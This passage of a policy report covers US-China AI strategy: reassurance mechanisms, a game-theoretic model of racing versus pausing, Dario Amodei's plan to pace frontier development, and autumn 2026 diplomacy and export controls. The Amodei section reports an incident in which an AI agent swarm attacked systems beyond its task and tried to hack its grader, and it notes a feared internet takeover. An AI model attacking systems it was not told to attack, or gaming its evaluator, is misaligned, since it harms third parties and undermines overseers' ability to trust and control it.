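| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can recover some of the cost | Building data centers that earn money only if foreign customers trust them |

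A penalty that is large today may not deter a country that has since become far more powerful. Losing $500 billion in trade should deter a government that stood to gain $300 billion by breaking a promise, but not one that stood to gain $10 trillion. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office, or become more ambitious once dominance seems achievable. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

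The other method is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible. This would matter more than intentions, but it may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest's more speculative mechanisms include escrow and automatic degradation. The US government could start sooner on other measures, including diplomacy, new rules on personnel and war powers, and provisions on sovereignty in model specs, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave.

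Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they may already doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample them. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 50, 60 and 70 percent, each conditional on the ones before it. They would then see a 21 percent chance of being trampled. If American measures halved the last figure, that chance would fall to 10.5 percent, which might be enough to dissuade leaders who would attack if it reached 15 percent.

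But this kind of restraint would still allow most actions in the gray zone. The United States could keep its promise while using chip supplies to win trade concessions, because that wouldn't threaten anyone's survival. A promise not to use AI for any coercion would cover more, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as coercion and when AI was responsible for it.

### When a moratorium serves both sides

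Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest alone would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. In their game, each state chooses to race or to pause. Four variables affect the choice:

- *Δ*, the capability gap, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
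- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build it.

Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state that pauses. The game leads to four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do | Main reason |
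|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would cost too much |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a mutual pause but fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe |

Preemption is most common when the states are almost level, because a small sprint could then decide the race.

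A simplified version of the game shows why a smaller winner's advantage makes a moratorium easier. Let the two states be equally capable, and assume that a state racing alone always wins and that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so a pause is worth 1 − *W*/2 to each. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If *C* is 2, the payoffs are:

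| Choices | Winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.65 each |
| Only one races | 0.55 for the racer, −0.30 for the other | 0.55 for the racer, −0.05 for the other |
| Both race | 0.13 each | 0.25 each |

When the winner takes everything, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. With the smaller advantage, a state loses less by coming second, so a mutual pause is worth more to it than racing alone. Each state then prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In this version, a mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least *W*/0.3 − 1, a threshold that falls from about 2.3 to 1.3 when *W* falls from 1 to 0.7.

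In the full model, states also race less readily when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls are weak evidence of how much leaders in Washington would sacrifice to avoid that danger, and even weaker evidence of how much leaders in Beijing would.

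The same arithmetic makes a moratorium on weaker AI look unlikely. If racing carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and *W* were 0.7, a mutual pause would be stable only if a catastrophe were at least 34 times as bad as a safe win was good. Guaranteed access to benefits might help more, because it would reduce *W* directly.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a course between racing and pausing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The essay says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating it. Amodei worries that within 6 to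 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The plan would slow improvements in capability without halting training. It has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
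3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could pace development without giving up its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies." By Bauschard's account, Amodei's essay allows democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

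Dan Wang estimates that this would allow six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. The United States could be more cautious only if it widened its lead. The essay therefore calls for Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

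In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) still supports coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls," and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also proposes laws that would require outside evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Extending this practice to China would face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access could learn Anthropic's training methods.

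China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI," according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act.

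These objections are strongest against global coordination. China has little reason to join a slowdown that keeps it behind, unless its leaders also fear losing control of AI or get something in return, such as chips or guaranteed access to models. The first two steps don't need China's consent. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic would therefore benefit from a slowdown that kept every company in its present place.

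### US-China diplomacy in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in September. They agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI and planned an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of this limits what either country may build, but the channel could help the two governments work out whether a failed training run or an AI agent's attack on foreign computers was an accident.

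The November meeting in Shenzhen added the promise about military decisions and the "minimum guardrails," a phrase that leaves their content open.

The two governments publicly disagree about rules for AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while it is behind, since safety rules might slow the leader more. Zhao's account suggests Beijing would be less enthusiastic about a deal that froze the present gap.

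American policy is also divided over chips. A day after the new export controls took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new controls, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington could strain the improved US-China relationship. Others thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his position, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

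On December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington could use technology controls to bargain with China or enforce them strictly, but considered a middle path more likely than either. In a bargain, Washington could offer China access to chips in return for limits on AI. If it refuses to sell chips under any conditions, it will have to find another reason for Beijing to accept a deal that leaves the United States ahead.
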